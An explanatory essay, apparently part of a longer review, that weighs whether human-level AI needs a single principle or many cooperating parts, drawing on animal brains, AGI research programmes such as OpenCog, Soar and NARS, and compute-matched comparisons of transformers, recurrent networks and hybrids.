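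3. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
4. English text contains about one bit of information per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles.

He compares this with the brain's wiring. Describing 100 trillion connections with ten numbers each would take about 70 quadrillion bits, or roughly half a billion times as many. The genes can therefore provide only a general plan, and growth and experience must determine the individual connections. This conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees, because even the whole human genome, at about 6 billion bits, is more than 10 million times too small to hold such a description.

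The figure of 125 million bits is much less secure. It may be too high, because many of the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA probably have no effect on the brain or anything else. It may also be too low, because a full description would have to include where in the genome each difference is, which could more than double the total. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought are in the part that differs, but the figure leaves out everything that humans share with chimpanzees. An engineer would also have to build the shared abilities, which include seeing, remembering, planning and learning from others.

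DNA is also an incomplete description of a brain, because genes work only with the existing chemistry of a living cell. A short computer program can similarly do a great deal by calling software that other people have written. An engineer who had to reproduce the effect of one gene without a cell might need a very long program. Children also learn much from other people that is not in their DNA.

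Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the brain's design is simple. A 1,000-line program with 40 characters per line takes up about 320,000 bits, so Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold nearly 400 such programs, which is plenty for a Minsky-style society of different processes. The estimate makes it more plausible that people could one day understand the brain's design, as Nielsen hopes, but it doesn't show whether that design has one main idea or hundreds.

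Nielsen leans towards a simple algorithm, but he doesn't believe that anyone will find a program of up to 1,000 lines, or an easily described network, that produces human-level AI. He still recommends acting as though such a program exists, because the search may produce the ideas for a longer one, and he expects that researchers will need many ideas. His prediction about program length looks less safe now, because a few hundred lines of code can define and train a small transformer with standard software libraries. The strongest AI systems need far more engineering, but their basic learning procedure is short.

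### Birds and octopuses

Evolution offers a partial test of the multiple-routes view, because some clever animals are only distantly related to us. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Both groups have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. Much of the bird pallium consists of clusters of neurons without the cortex's six layers. Biologists have long debated whether the two groups inherited their more complex circuits from that ancestor or evolved them separately.

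Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 favour the view that birds and mammals evolved complex brains separately. NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) explains the two main kinds of evidence. Fernando García-Moreno's laboratory compared how the pallium develops in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with similar roles in the adult brain formed at different times and in different places in each species, which suggests that they were not inherited from a common ancestor.

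For the other evidence, the researchers recorded which genes were active in individual neurons and compared hundreds of these genes across species. Inhibitory neurons quieten other neurons, and birds have kept most of the ones that all vertebrates share. But most of birds' excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, have evolved in their own way. The exceptions include some neurons in the hippocampus, which seem to be very old.

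These methods show where circuits came from, but to learn what the circuits compute, researchers have to look at behaviour and at how the neurons connect.

Corvids, the crow family, can do many things that people once thought only apes could do. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull insects out of holes. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that wild crows of the same species also bend their tools, so Betty may have been adapting a natural habit rather than showing sudden insight. Western scrub jays that have stolen food from other birds tend to move their own hidden food if another bird saw them hide it. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and contains some 2 billion neurons, packed more tightly than in a mammal's brain.

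Octopuses are a more independent case because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a small worm. An octopus has about 500 million neurons. Its central brain forms a ring around its gullet, but more than half of its neurons are in its arms, which can control some of their movements without the brain. Octopuses can learn to open jars, and divers in Indonesia have filmed them carrying coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assembling them into a shelter.

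Some evidence suggests that these separately evolved brains reached similar solutions. In 2020, researchers in Germany traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory areas, the fibres crossed at right angles, much as they do in the columns and layers of mammalian cortex. If birds and mammals evolved similar circuits from different neurons, those circuits are probably a good solution to a shared problem. Binyamin Hochner's laboratory in Jerusalem studied a part of the octopus brain that is important for memory. Connections there grow stronger with use, as they do in a mammal's hippocampus, but the underlying chemistry is different.

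This fits a shared principle with several implementations, though similar wiring doesn't prove that two circuits perform the same computation. Birds and mammals also inherited a hippocampus and basal ganglia from the same ancestor, so their brains are in some respects two versions of one design. Even the octopus learns by changing the connections between neurons. Every brain that has evolved is made of neurons, so we can't learn from animals whether a quite different mechanism, such as a program of explicit rules, would also work.

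Complex learning evolved more than once, as corvids and octopuses show, but neither group reached human-level intelligence. In the flight analogy, complex learning is like getting off the ground, which can be done in several ways. Human-level intelligence, like orbit, may allow fewer methods. These animals may instead have faced other obstacles. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, so they have little chance to learn from one another, and a bird that grew a much larger brain would have trouble flying.

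### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, takes animals as evidence that "human-level" is the wrong target. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that if intelligence had a single scale, people could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. Nobody knows how to do this. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly thinks each species has its own mixture of abilities, and the human mixture is just as specialised as the others.

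Kelly also compares AI with flight. No animal flies with propellers on a fixed wing, and he expects AI to produce ways of thinking that no animal has. He expects different routes to lead to different kinds of mind, whereas Goertzel expects them all to lead to general intelligence.

One reply is that people's mental abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general ability, *g*, lay behind them all. Later tests of vocabulary, memory, reasoning and many other skills showed the same pattern. If k tests all have a correlation of r with one another, a single overall score can account for this share of the variation in the results:

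(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests correlate with each other at 0.4, which is fairly typical, a single number can capture 46 per cent of the variance in people's scores, which is a lot but still less than half.

However, Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many independent abilities could also produce correlated scores. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, equally important abilities, and each test draws on a random 40 per cent of them. Any two tests will then share some abilities, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.4. So *g* is compatible with both a single algorithm and many separate parts.

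The correlations also come from comparing people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so they can't show how to rank a person against an octopus. Kelly may therefore be right that no single scale covers all minds, even though test scores usefully summarize differences between people.

Human-level AI doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete, however one weights the events. Similarly, a system could match people at each kind of intellectual work without anyone combining the results into one number. Kelly doubts that any single system will outdo people at everything, because every design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose tool can't beat specialised ones. This is a reasonable rule for physical machines, but it has held up less well for software. General language models have overtaken many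 specialised programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, and a general system can also run specialised programs.

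## Research programmes built on one principle or on many parts

Several research groups have spent decades trying to build general intelligence directly, some from many cooperating parts and others from a single principle. None has succeeded, but their programs show what each approach can do in practice, and the changes some groups had to make to their designs are also informative.

### Minsky's agents and Papert's warning

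In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described a mind as many small processes, or agents, none of them intelligent by itself. A child who stacks blocks uses an agent named Builder, which only switches on other agents. One chooses a place for the tower, another adds blocks, and a third decides when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies in turn on agents that find a block, grasp it and put it down. Minsky argued that no single trick makes us intelligent.

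Minsky's book presented a theory of the mind more than a design for a program. It described few agents in enough detail to run on a computer, and nobody has built the whole society of agents.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's longtime collaborator, attacked the search for universal mechanisms in "One AI or Many?", an essay in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988). His targets included Allen Newell, who wanted to express all knowledge as if-then rules, and the researchers reviving neural networks. Papert thought they made the same mistake as someone who tries to explain a tiger's stripes by the structure of DNA. All animals have DNA, so its structure can't explain why tigers have stripes and lions don't. Similarly, a mechanism common to playing chess and falling in love would not explain the difference between them.

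He also doubted that neural networks would work on larger problems. His example was a network that learned to answer "yes" when two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. A network with a single layer can't do this. It answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some threshold t. Both weights must be greater than t for it to get (1, 0) and (0, 1) right, and t must be at least 0 for it to answer "no" to (0, 0). But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the network wrongly answers "yes" to (1, 1).

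A network with an extra layer learned the task, but only after 2,232 training cycles. Papert pointed out that each half of the task, recognising (1, 0) or recognising (0, 1), is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that for some simple networks, combining two tasks can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. He warned that networks "scale very badly", and he expected AI to turn away from universal mechanisms.

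Instead, networks with billions of weights now handle thousands of tasks at once, and training on one task often helps with another. Papert's point about explanation has held up better. Gradient descent trains one network to translate and another to play Go, but knowing this does not tell an engineer why one of them needed more data. This is a problem for people who want a unifying principle, though people who only want a single algorithm that works can accept it.

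### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel has been building systems with many parts since 1997, starting with Webmind, followed by the Novamente Cognition Engine, OpenCog in 2008, and now OpenCog Hyperon. *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) sets out a design for human-level AI to run on OpenCog. He gives the design many parts because he thinks that intelligence depends on patterns across a system's whole store of knowledge, and that nobody has found one algorithm that produces them. In his view, earlier attempts to combine algorithms failed because their designers did not fit the algorithms together closely enough.

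In OpenCog, the methods all work on one shared store, the Atomspace. It is a network of nodes and links in which a link can connect several nodes or other links. The statement "Ann believes that Bob is nice" can therefore point to the statement "Bob is nice".

Goertzel illustrates the design with a thought experiment about a finished system. A teacher asks a robot, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." After a few false starts, the robot builds a figure with four wheels and a human torso and calls it a "car man". No OpenCog robot has done this. The table lists the design's main methods and a job each could do in this task.

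| Kind of knowledge | Method | Possible job |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Logic with probabilities | Work out what would be new to the teacher |
| Skills | Evolutionary search through small programs | Find a sequence of moves that assembles the figure |
| Real and imagined events | Simulation | Check whether the figure would fall over |
| Sights and movements | Deep learning | Recognise the blocks and guide the hand |
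| What to attend to | Importance scores that spread along links | Bring cars and people to the other methods' attention |

Another process, concept blending, could combine "car" and "man" into a new idea.

Cognitive synergy is the help that these methods give one another. Suppose the robot has 10 blocks and can put each in any of 20 places. There are about 10 trillion arrangements, so many that the evolutionary search gets stuck. Logic can't find the whole design either, but it can use what the system knows about cars and bodies to infer that wheels go at the bottom and a head goes on top. If that leaves five places for each block, only about 10 million arrangements remain, and the search can continue.

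In his 2017 paper on synergy, Goertzel defines a process as stuck when it sees no step that it can confidently expect to bring the system much closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Asking for help must also be cheap enough. If process A hands a problem to process B, the exchange is worthwhile when

cost of translating for B + cost of B's work + cost of translating back < cost of A's working alone

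For example, a system may have the information that Bob is nice and need to determine whether he is helpful. Turning this into a problem for evolutionary search and translating the answer back may take less computation than completing the inference by logic. Goertzel conjectures that methods work best together when they are neither too similar nor too different. If they are too similar, they get stuck in the same places, and if too different, they can't use each other's partial results.

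An experimenter could test for synergy by counting how often two processes get stuck at the same time and measuring the resources they use. But in 2017 Goertzel admitted that his case for synergy in OpenCog was "hand-wavy", and that nobody had systematically studied it even for two of the system's methods for forming concepts. The programme's central idea was still largely untested 20 years after Webmind.

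OpenCog has been used to control a virtual dog that played fetch, analyse genetic data, and predict risk from clinicians' notes. According to OpenCog's project page, the Atomspace was active and stable as of 2025. The page lists the probabilistic logic engine and the original evolutionary program among the project's "fossils", experiments that taught the developers something but "turned out to be unworkable". Hyperon's developers want new versions of both, so they evidently blame the old software rather than the methods.

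Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, explain why they started almost from scratch. OpenCog was hard to use and to scale up, and when two developers connected it to neural-network software, it was far slower than the networks. Hyperon has a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored as entries in the Atomspace, as facts are. A programmer can enter the rule that every human is mortal and ask what follows from Socrates being human. Because the rule is an ordinary entry, other processes can also examine or rewrite it, which they couldn't easily do with a rule inside a Python program.

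This should make it easier for different methods to cooperate, but it does not guarantee that their cooperation will produce general intelligence. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025) still presents the system as a practical path to human-level AI and beyond. No Hyperon system has yet shown anything like the range of abilities of a large language model.

### Soar's growing list of parts

Newell took the opposite approach. He and Herbert Simon had proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that manipulates symbols by formal rules, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychologists should stop collecting separate theories of memory, attention and problem-solving and build one system that does everything. His candidate was Soar, which he had begun developing with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom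 in the early 1980s.

Soar treats every task as a search for a series of steps from the present situation to a goal. If-then rules suggest the next step. When the rules don't determine which step to take, Soar reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal of resolving it. For instance, if the rules don't determine which of two blocks a robot should move, Soar might simulate each move and find that one would block the other. Soar then saves the result as a new rule, so the same impasse doesn't arise again. This process, called "chunking", was for many years Soar's only way of learning.

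Newell expected chunking to explain why people improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In many skills, the time T for a task falls with the number of practice trials N according to

T = BN^(−α)

where B is the time for the first trial and α sets how fast the person improves. If α is 0.3, each doubling of practice cuts the time by 19 per cent. Programs that learned by chunking did produce curves of this kind. Soar also handled large practical tasks. In a US military exercise in 1997, a version of it flew about 700 simulated aircraft missions in 48 hours, using thousands of rules that people had written.

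Soar's developers wanted as few separate mechanisms as possible. For years Soar had one kind of long-term memory and one way of learning. But according to the project's own description, quoted by Wang, they reconsidered this when they tried to make the system capture all the knowledge available to it as it ran. They added reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and for past events, each with its own way of learning.

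This is good evidence that many parts are useful, because it comes from people who had hoped to do without them. But it may apply only to systems built on rules. If-then rules are a clumsy way to store memories of particular events, and a system that started with a different mechanism might have needed fewer added parts.

### Wang's single logic and his dispute with Goertzel

Pei Wang worked with Goertzel on Novamente but thinks a mind should grow from one technique. He regards intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, an intelligent system never has all the relevant facts or enough time to consider those it has, yet must still respond to questions nobody planned for. Wang derives the design of his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) from this assumption.

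NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it, its frequency f and confidence c are

f = w⁺/w

c = w/(w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. After seeing 10 swans, nine of them white, the system believes that swans are white with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91. After seeing only one swan, a white one, it would have a frequency of 1 but a confidence of 0.5. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can change any belief learned from experience.

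In NARS, a conclusion is less certain than the beliefs it is deduced from. The system multiplies the frequencies of two beliefs to get the conclusion's frequency, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get its confidence. Two beliefs that each have a frequency and confidence of 0.9 give a conclusion with a frequency of 0.81 and a confidence of 0.66. To save time, the system works most on the beliefs and questions with the highest priority, gives the best answer it has found so far, and forgets what it seldom uses.

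Wang expects reasoning, learning and planning all to come from this one process. Versions of NARS have learned simple games, controlled small robots and picked out events such as jaywalking in street-camera video. A single logic produced these results, but they cover a small part of what people can do.

Wang objects to joining separate methods because each comes with its own theory, and existing AI techniques are too fragmented and rigid to work well together. For example, one program's 0.9 might mean a 90 per cent chance while another's means a close resemblance, and multiplying them would give a number with no clear meaning. Designing the overall architecture first doesn't remove the difficulty, because the designer must still divide the mind into separate functions and coordinate them. Wang acknowledges that his own approach has a different problem, since one technique may not be versatile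 enough.

Goertzel agrees that methods from separate research communities fit together badly, so he proposes designing them for one another from the start. He compares them to the organs of the body, which function differently but work together because they evolved together. The shared store is supposed to provide a common language so that one method can interpret another's partial results.

This is a fair reply in principle, but nobody has yet shown that OpenCog works or that NARS's single logic is versatile enough. Connell and Livingston (2007), in *Four Paths to AI*, add that Wang's approach is risky because a bad choice of core principle can be disastrous when so much else depends on it. A designer with many parts can replace the ones that fail, although Goertzel's team eventually replaced nearly all of theirs.

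The best evidence for Wang's strategy is in his own classification, where he groups ChatGPT with NARS among projects that start with one technique and extend it. The most successful general system on his list was therefore built the way he recommends, but with a technique that is not derived from his logic.

### Principles taken from the brain

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes a broader principle than Wang's. According to the free energy principle, living things act so as to keep down a quantity that measures how badly their beliefs fit what they observe:

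F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(o, s)], summed over every possible cause s

Here o is the observation, q(s) is how strongly the creature believes in each cause s, and p(o, s) is the probability its model of the world gives to the cause and the observation together.

Suppose you hear a thump at night. Before you heard it, you thought there was a 90 per cent chance that only the cat was about and a 10 per cent chance that there was a burglar. The cat makes such a thump on 10 per cent of nights, and a burglar would make one 50 per cent of the time. If you keep your original beliefs, the free energy, F, is 2.14. If you lower the probability of the cat to 64 per cent, as the laws of probability require, F drops to 1.97, its lowest possible value. You can then turn on the light to find out more. Friston's theory treats perceiving, learning and acting as parts of one process.

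This principle, like Poggio's, covers much more than intelligence. Friston applies it even to single cells, so it can't by itself explain why people are more intelligent than bacteria. He also says that experiments can refute particular models built on the principle but not the principle itself. Critics have asked why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark room. Friston answers that animals expect to eat and move about, so a dark room would soon surprise them. That seems right, but it means that much of the explanation comes from the animal's built-in expectations, not from the principle.

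In 2025 Friston and colleagues at the company Verses tested a program of this kind, AXIOM, on 10 simple video games designed for the purpose. It learned to play within 10,000 steps and generally did better in that time than strong deep-learning programs. Although the project is based on one principle, AXIOM has separate models for picking out objects, classifying them, predicting their movements and predicting what happens when they interact.

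Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains project builds on Mountcastle's idea that every column of the cortex does the same job. Hawkins thinks each column learns models of whole objects by recording what it senses at each location on the object, and that the columns then vote on which object it is. If one fingertip feels a curved surface, the object could be a ball, a bottle or a cup, but if another feels a handle, only the cup fits both.

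Hawkins's earlier system, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, predicted streams of data and detected anomalies in them. The current project's program, Monty, learns objects by moving a sensor over them. In simulations it has learned to recognise 77 household objects and their orientations from relatively little experience. Hawkins expects the same mechanism to handle language and mathematics, by treating ideas as locations in a more abstract space, but no one has yet demonstrated this with Monty.

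### Domingos's search for a master algorithm

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposed that a single algorithm could learn all knowledge from data. He described five schools of machine learning, each with its own favourite method: working backwards from facts to rules, gradient descent in neural networks, simulated evolution, probabilistic inference, and comparison with similar cases. Domingos thought each school had solved part of the problem and the master algorithm would combine their solutions.

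In 2025 he published *Tensor Logic*, which proposes one programming language for all of these methods. It starts from a similarity between logic and neural networks. Let P(x, y) be 1 if x is a parent of y and 0 otherwise. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent then becomes

G(x, z) = step(Σ P(x, y)P(y, z)), summed over every person y

where "step" turns any positive number into 1. If Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's, the term for Bob is 1 × 1, so Ann is Carol's grandparent. A layer of a neural network does the same kind of arithmetic. Domingos shows how to write logic programs, transformers and several other methods as equations of this form. One can also replace the sharp step with a smooth function and use gradient descent to learn the numbers.

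The algebra is correct, and it could make mixed systems much easier to build. But a common language for many methods is less than the single learning algorithm Domingos sought. Two programs in tensor logic can differ as much as a theorem prover and an image classifier, and a programmer still has to choose between them. In practice this brings Domingos close to Goertzel, who also wants different methods to share one language. *Tensor Logic* mainly shows that the notation can express known methods, so its value for building a more capable learner is still untested.

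### Letting a search find the design

Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that researchers may not have to choose the principle or the parts themselves. He says most of them follow a manual path, in which they discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and leave others to combine them. He lists dozens of candidates, from convolution to planning algorithms. Forty optional blocks can be combined in about a trillion ways, and a block that works well in one combination may fail in another.

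Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a search that produces a general intelligence automatically. It would have to discover architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the systems learn. He considers generating the environments the hardest part. He expects automatic search to replace hand design for learning systems, much as deep learning replaced hand-written detectors in image recognition around 2012. He also argues that this is the only approach we know can work, because evolution, a very simple algorithm, has produced human minds.

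Evolution used an enormous amount of computation, as Clune acknowledged, so its success doesn't show that researchers could ever have enough to repeat it. He thought his path was more likely than the manual path to succeed first, but he was very uncertain.

The evidence for automated search is mixed. When Clune wrote, it had produced the best design for a well-known image-recognition test, but the transformer, which people designed by hand, has had far more influence. In 2025 Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside it stayed the same, so the search improved only the tools and instructions around the model.

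Under Clune's proposal, a single simple search could produce a mind with hundreds of specialised parts. Minsky would then be right about the mind's structure, and the single-algorithm view would be right about how to produce it. Clune also expects different runs to produce very different intelligences, so one search could even find many routes to intelligence.

### Whether neural networks needed symbolic partners

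In 2018 Goertzel expected neural networks to need symbolic partners for abstract reasoning. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2022, he correctly predicted that chat programs based on transformers would soon fool an average person in a short, casual conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. But in 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that human-level AI would "defy achievement" by current language models or systems centred on them.

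Systems centred on language models have since learned to write complex software and prove new theorems, which is abstract reasoning by any ordinary standard. It is harder to say whether they did so without symbolic partners, because many run programs to test possible solutions or send their proofs to a proof checker, which applies the rules of logic exactly. Goertzel could fairly call the checker a symbolic partner. A defender of neural networks could reply that human mathematicians use checkers too, and that finding a proof takes far more intelligence than checking it.

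Training makes the question even harder, because symbolic software can contribute to the ability of a network that later reasons without it. For example, a developer can reward a network whenever a checker accepts its proof or its program passes tests.

In 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network needs a separate logic engine to reason abstractly, though symbolic tools probably do make networks more reliable and efficient.

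Even so, the use of such tools is weak evidence for cognitive synergy. Goertzel expected different methods to share unfinished work and help one another when they got stuck, and a program that only accepts or rejects a finished proof does much less.

### Small budgets

Most of these programmes have had far less money and computing power than the large AI laboratories. OpenCog's page appeals for volunteers and says that its commercial projects "don't pay the bills". If such a project would very probably fail even with the right idea, its failure is only weak evidence against the idea. Suppose a small project has a 95 per cent chance of failing if its approach is right and a 99 per cent chance if it is wrong. Someone who gave the approach a 50 per cent chance of being right should still give it about 49 per cent after the project fails. Soar's limits are stronger evidence against its approach,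 because it had military funding for decades.

In the same issue of Daedalus as Papert's essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus recall that by 1970 research on neural networks had shrunk to a few underfunded efforts, while symbolic AI researchers controlled the money, journals and graduate programmes. They thought it had been far too early to give up on either approach. The later success of neural networks showed that their poor early results were not proof that they could never work.

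A small group can still collect useful evidence by showing how its system improves with more data or computing power. Papert complained in 1988 that neural-network researchers had tested only toy problems and had no theory to show that their methods would work on larger ones. They eventually answered him by building larger networks, whose steady improvement helped to attract money for still larger networks. OpenCog, NARS and Monty face the same challenge, and even a modest budget would pay for the first few measurements of how their performance changes with more data or computing power.

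## Experiments that compare architectures at equal compute

Researchers compare neural-network architectures fairly by training them with the same amount of computation and repeating the test at several sizes. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether several architectures could lead to human-level AI, although most of the experiments concern language models.

### How to run a fair comparison

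Researchers train each architecture on the same text, put the same effort into tuning it, and measure its loss on text it has not seen. For each token (a word or word fragment), the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An average loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs.

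At each compute budget, the experimenters train models of several sizes, because a smaller model can read more text for the same compute and the best balance isn't obvious in advance. They take the lowest loss at each budget and fit a curve to these points, called a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is compute. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute grows.

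An architecture with a smaller A saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An architecture with a larger a has an advantage that grows with scale. If two architectures have the same a, the one with the lower reducible loss is worth this many times the compute:

(A₁/A₂)^(1/a)

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is compute, and one architecture's reducible loss is 10 per cent lower than another's at equal compute. If a = 0.05, the other architecture would need (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8, times as much compute to match it. If a = 0.1, it would need (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 3, times as much.

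Small experiments can miss an advantage in the exponent *a*. Suppose a new design has 10 per cent more reducible loss than its rival in a small test, but an exponent of 0.06 where the rival has 0.05. It would catch up only after compute had grown by a factor of about 14,000, and most laboratories would have dropped it long before then. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

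Tuning can matter as much as architecture. The standard recipe for LSTMs, an older kind of network, included dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. Using their values of 1.9 for the irreducible loss E and 0.067 for the LSTM's scaling exponent, removing dropout lowers the loss about as much as using eight times the compute. A researcher who had kept the standard recipe would have wrongly attributed the extra loss to the architecture.

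### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before the transformer, most neural language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. The LSTM, from 1997, was the most successful kind. A transformer instead compares each new token with a record of all the earlier ones. This gives it exact access to the whole text, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

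In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures and found that the best at one size was not always the best at another. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks trained with large amounts of compute matched transformers trained with similar amounts at image recognition. Many researchers had thought that convolutional networks would fall behind at that scale.

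Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with compute. They trained both on ordinary web text and tuned the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent, separately for each. The transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's 0.067. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves imply that the gap grows in proportion to

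C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gap by about 2.4. Extended to the budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the curves give a gap of about 77 times.

The largest model in this experiment had only 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The passages were 128 tokens long, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage, given what Kaplan's team found about later tokens. But the training procedure traced the LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer connections.

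Newer recurrent networks lack one of the LSTM's main handicaps, so this result alone is weak evidence that the transformer is special. An LSTM must finish processing one token before starting the next, so it can't make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The newer networks update their memories by a simpler, linear rule, which lets a computer process a whole training passage in parallel.

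One of these networks is xLSTM, whose developers include Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the original LSTM. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web pages. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

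Beck and colleagues suggest this is because updating a fixed memory takes less computation than comparing every token with every other, so an xLSTM can have more weights for the same compute. When they plotted loss against size for the best models at each compute budget, the two architectures fell close to a single line. If that holds more widely, the number of weights a compute budget allows may matter more than the mechanism that connects the tokens.

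Hochreiter and two co-authors work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study also measured only loss and speed. Even so, it shows that not every recurrent network has the LSTM's poor exponent. Dismissing recurrence altogether in 2018 because the recurrent networks of the day scaled poorly would have been a mistake.

### Exact recall and hybrids

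An average loss can hide a serious weakness at recalling exact details from many pages earlier, because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on such details. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) shows this with models of about 1 billion weights. It compares a transformer, Mamba (a recurrent design based on equations from signal processing) and two hybrids of them. One hybrid alternated transformer layers with Mamba layers, and the other put both mechanisms side by side within some of its layers. Each model was trained with 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and then trained further on each task.

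| Architecture | Loss | Summarising government reports (score) | Trivia questions (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 20.6 | 51.9 |
| Mamba | 2.736 | 13.1 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 19.6 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid, mixed within layers | 2.709 | 20.8 | 51.0 |

Mamba had a lower loss than the transformer but did far worse at summarising reports and answering trivia questions. Both tasks require a model to find particular facts in a long text. Mamba matched the transformer on a set of questions about short passages, so its weakness is fairly specific.

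Bae and colleagues also hid a random seven-digit number in texts of up to 14,000 tokens and asked the models to repeat it. The transformer failed almost completely beyond 8,000 tokens, the length of its training passages, while Mamba did poorly when the number was far back in the text. The hybrids still found it in texts up to about one and a half times their training length. The order of the layers also mattered, as a hybrid with its transformer layers at the front did worse than either pure design.

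Which architecture does better can also depend on what the experimenters hold equal. When every model was trained on the same 60 billion tokens, Mamba's loss was slightly higher than the transformer's. Mamba needs less compute per token, so at equal compute it could be trained on 73 billion tokens, which brought its loss below the transformer's. A laboratory short of chips and one short of good training text might reasonably choose different architectures.

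Hybrids have also done well in a much larger test. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a recurrent kind called Gated DeltaNet. Each recurrent layer keeps its memory in a grid of numbers S and updates it at every token:

S ← αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The layer computes a label k and content v from the current token. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old memories fade. The bracket changes what the memory already held under k by an amount that depends on β, also between 0 and 1. The last term stores v under k. To read the memory, the layer multiplies S by a query.

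The grid stays the same size however long the text is, so a recurrent layer can't keep every detail of a long text. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one of these layers needs about 1 megabyte of memory, whereas a standard attention layer needs about 500.

Merrill and colleagues tested small networks on three tasks written as short computer programs. The recall task was to look up one entry in a long list of 0s and 1s. The transformer was almost perfect, but the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 68 per cent with 128 entries, where guessing would give 50. The state-tracking task was to follow a series of changes to some values and report one of them at the end. The recurrent network was almost perfect, while the transformer got rapidly worse as the series grew longer. The last task combined the two, and the network had to work out from a series of changes which entry to look up. Both pure networks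 got worse as this task became harder, but the hybrid solved it almost perfectly.

The 2 in the formula lets the update multiply a stored value by anything from 1 down to −1, so the memory can flip the value's sign, as it might to record a switch going on and off. Without the 2, the lowest multiplier is 0, and a value can shrink but never change sign. When the researchers removed the 2, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57 per cent for long programs, even though a diagram of the network would look the same.

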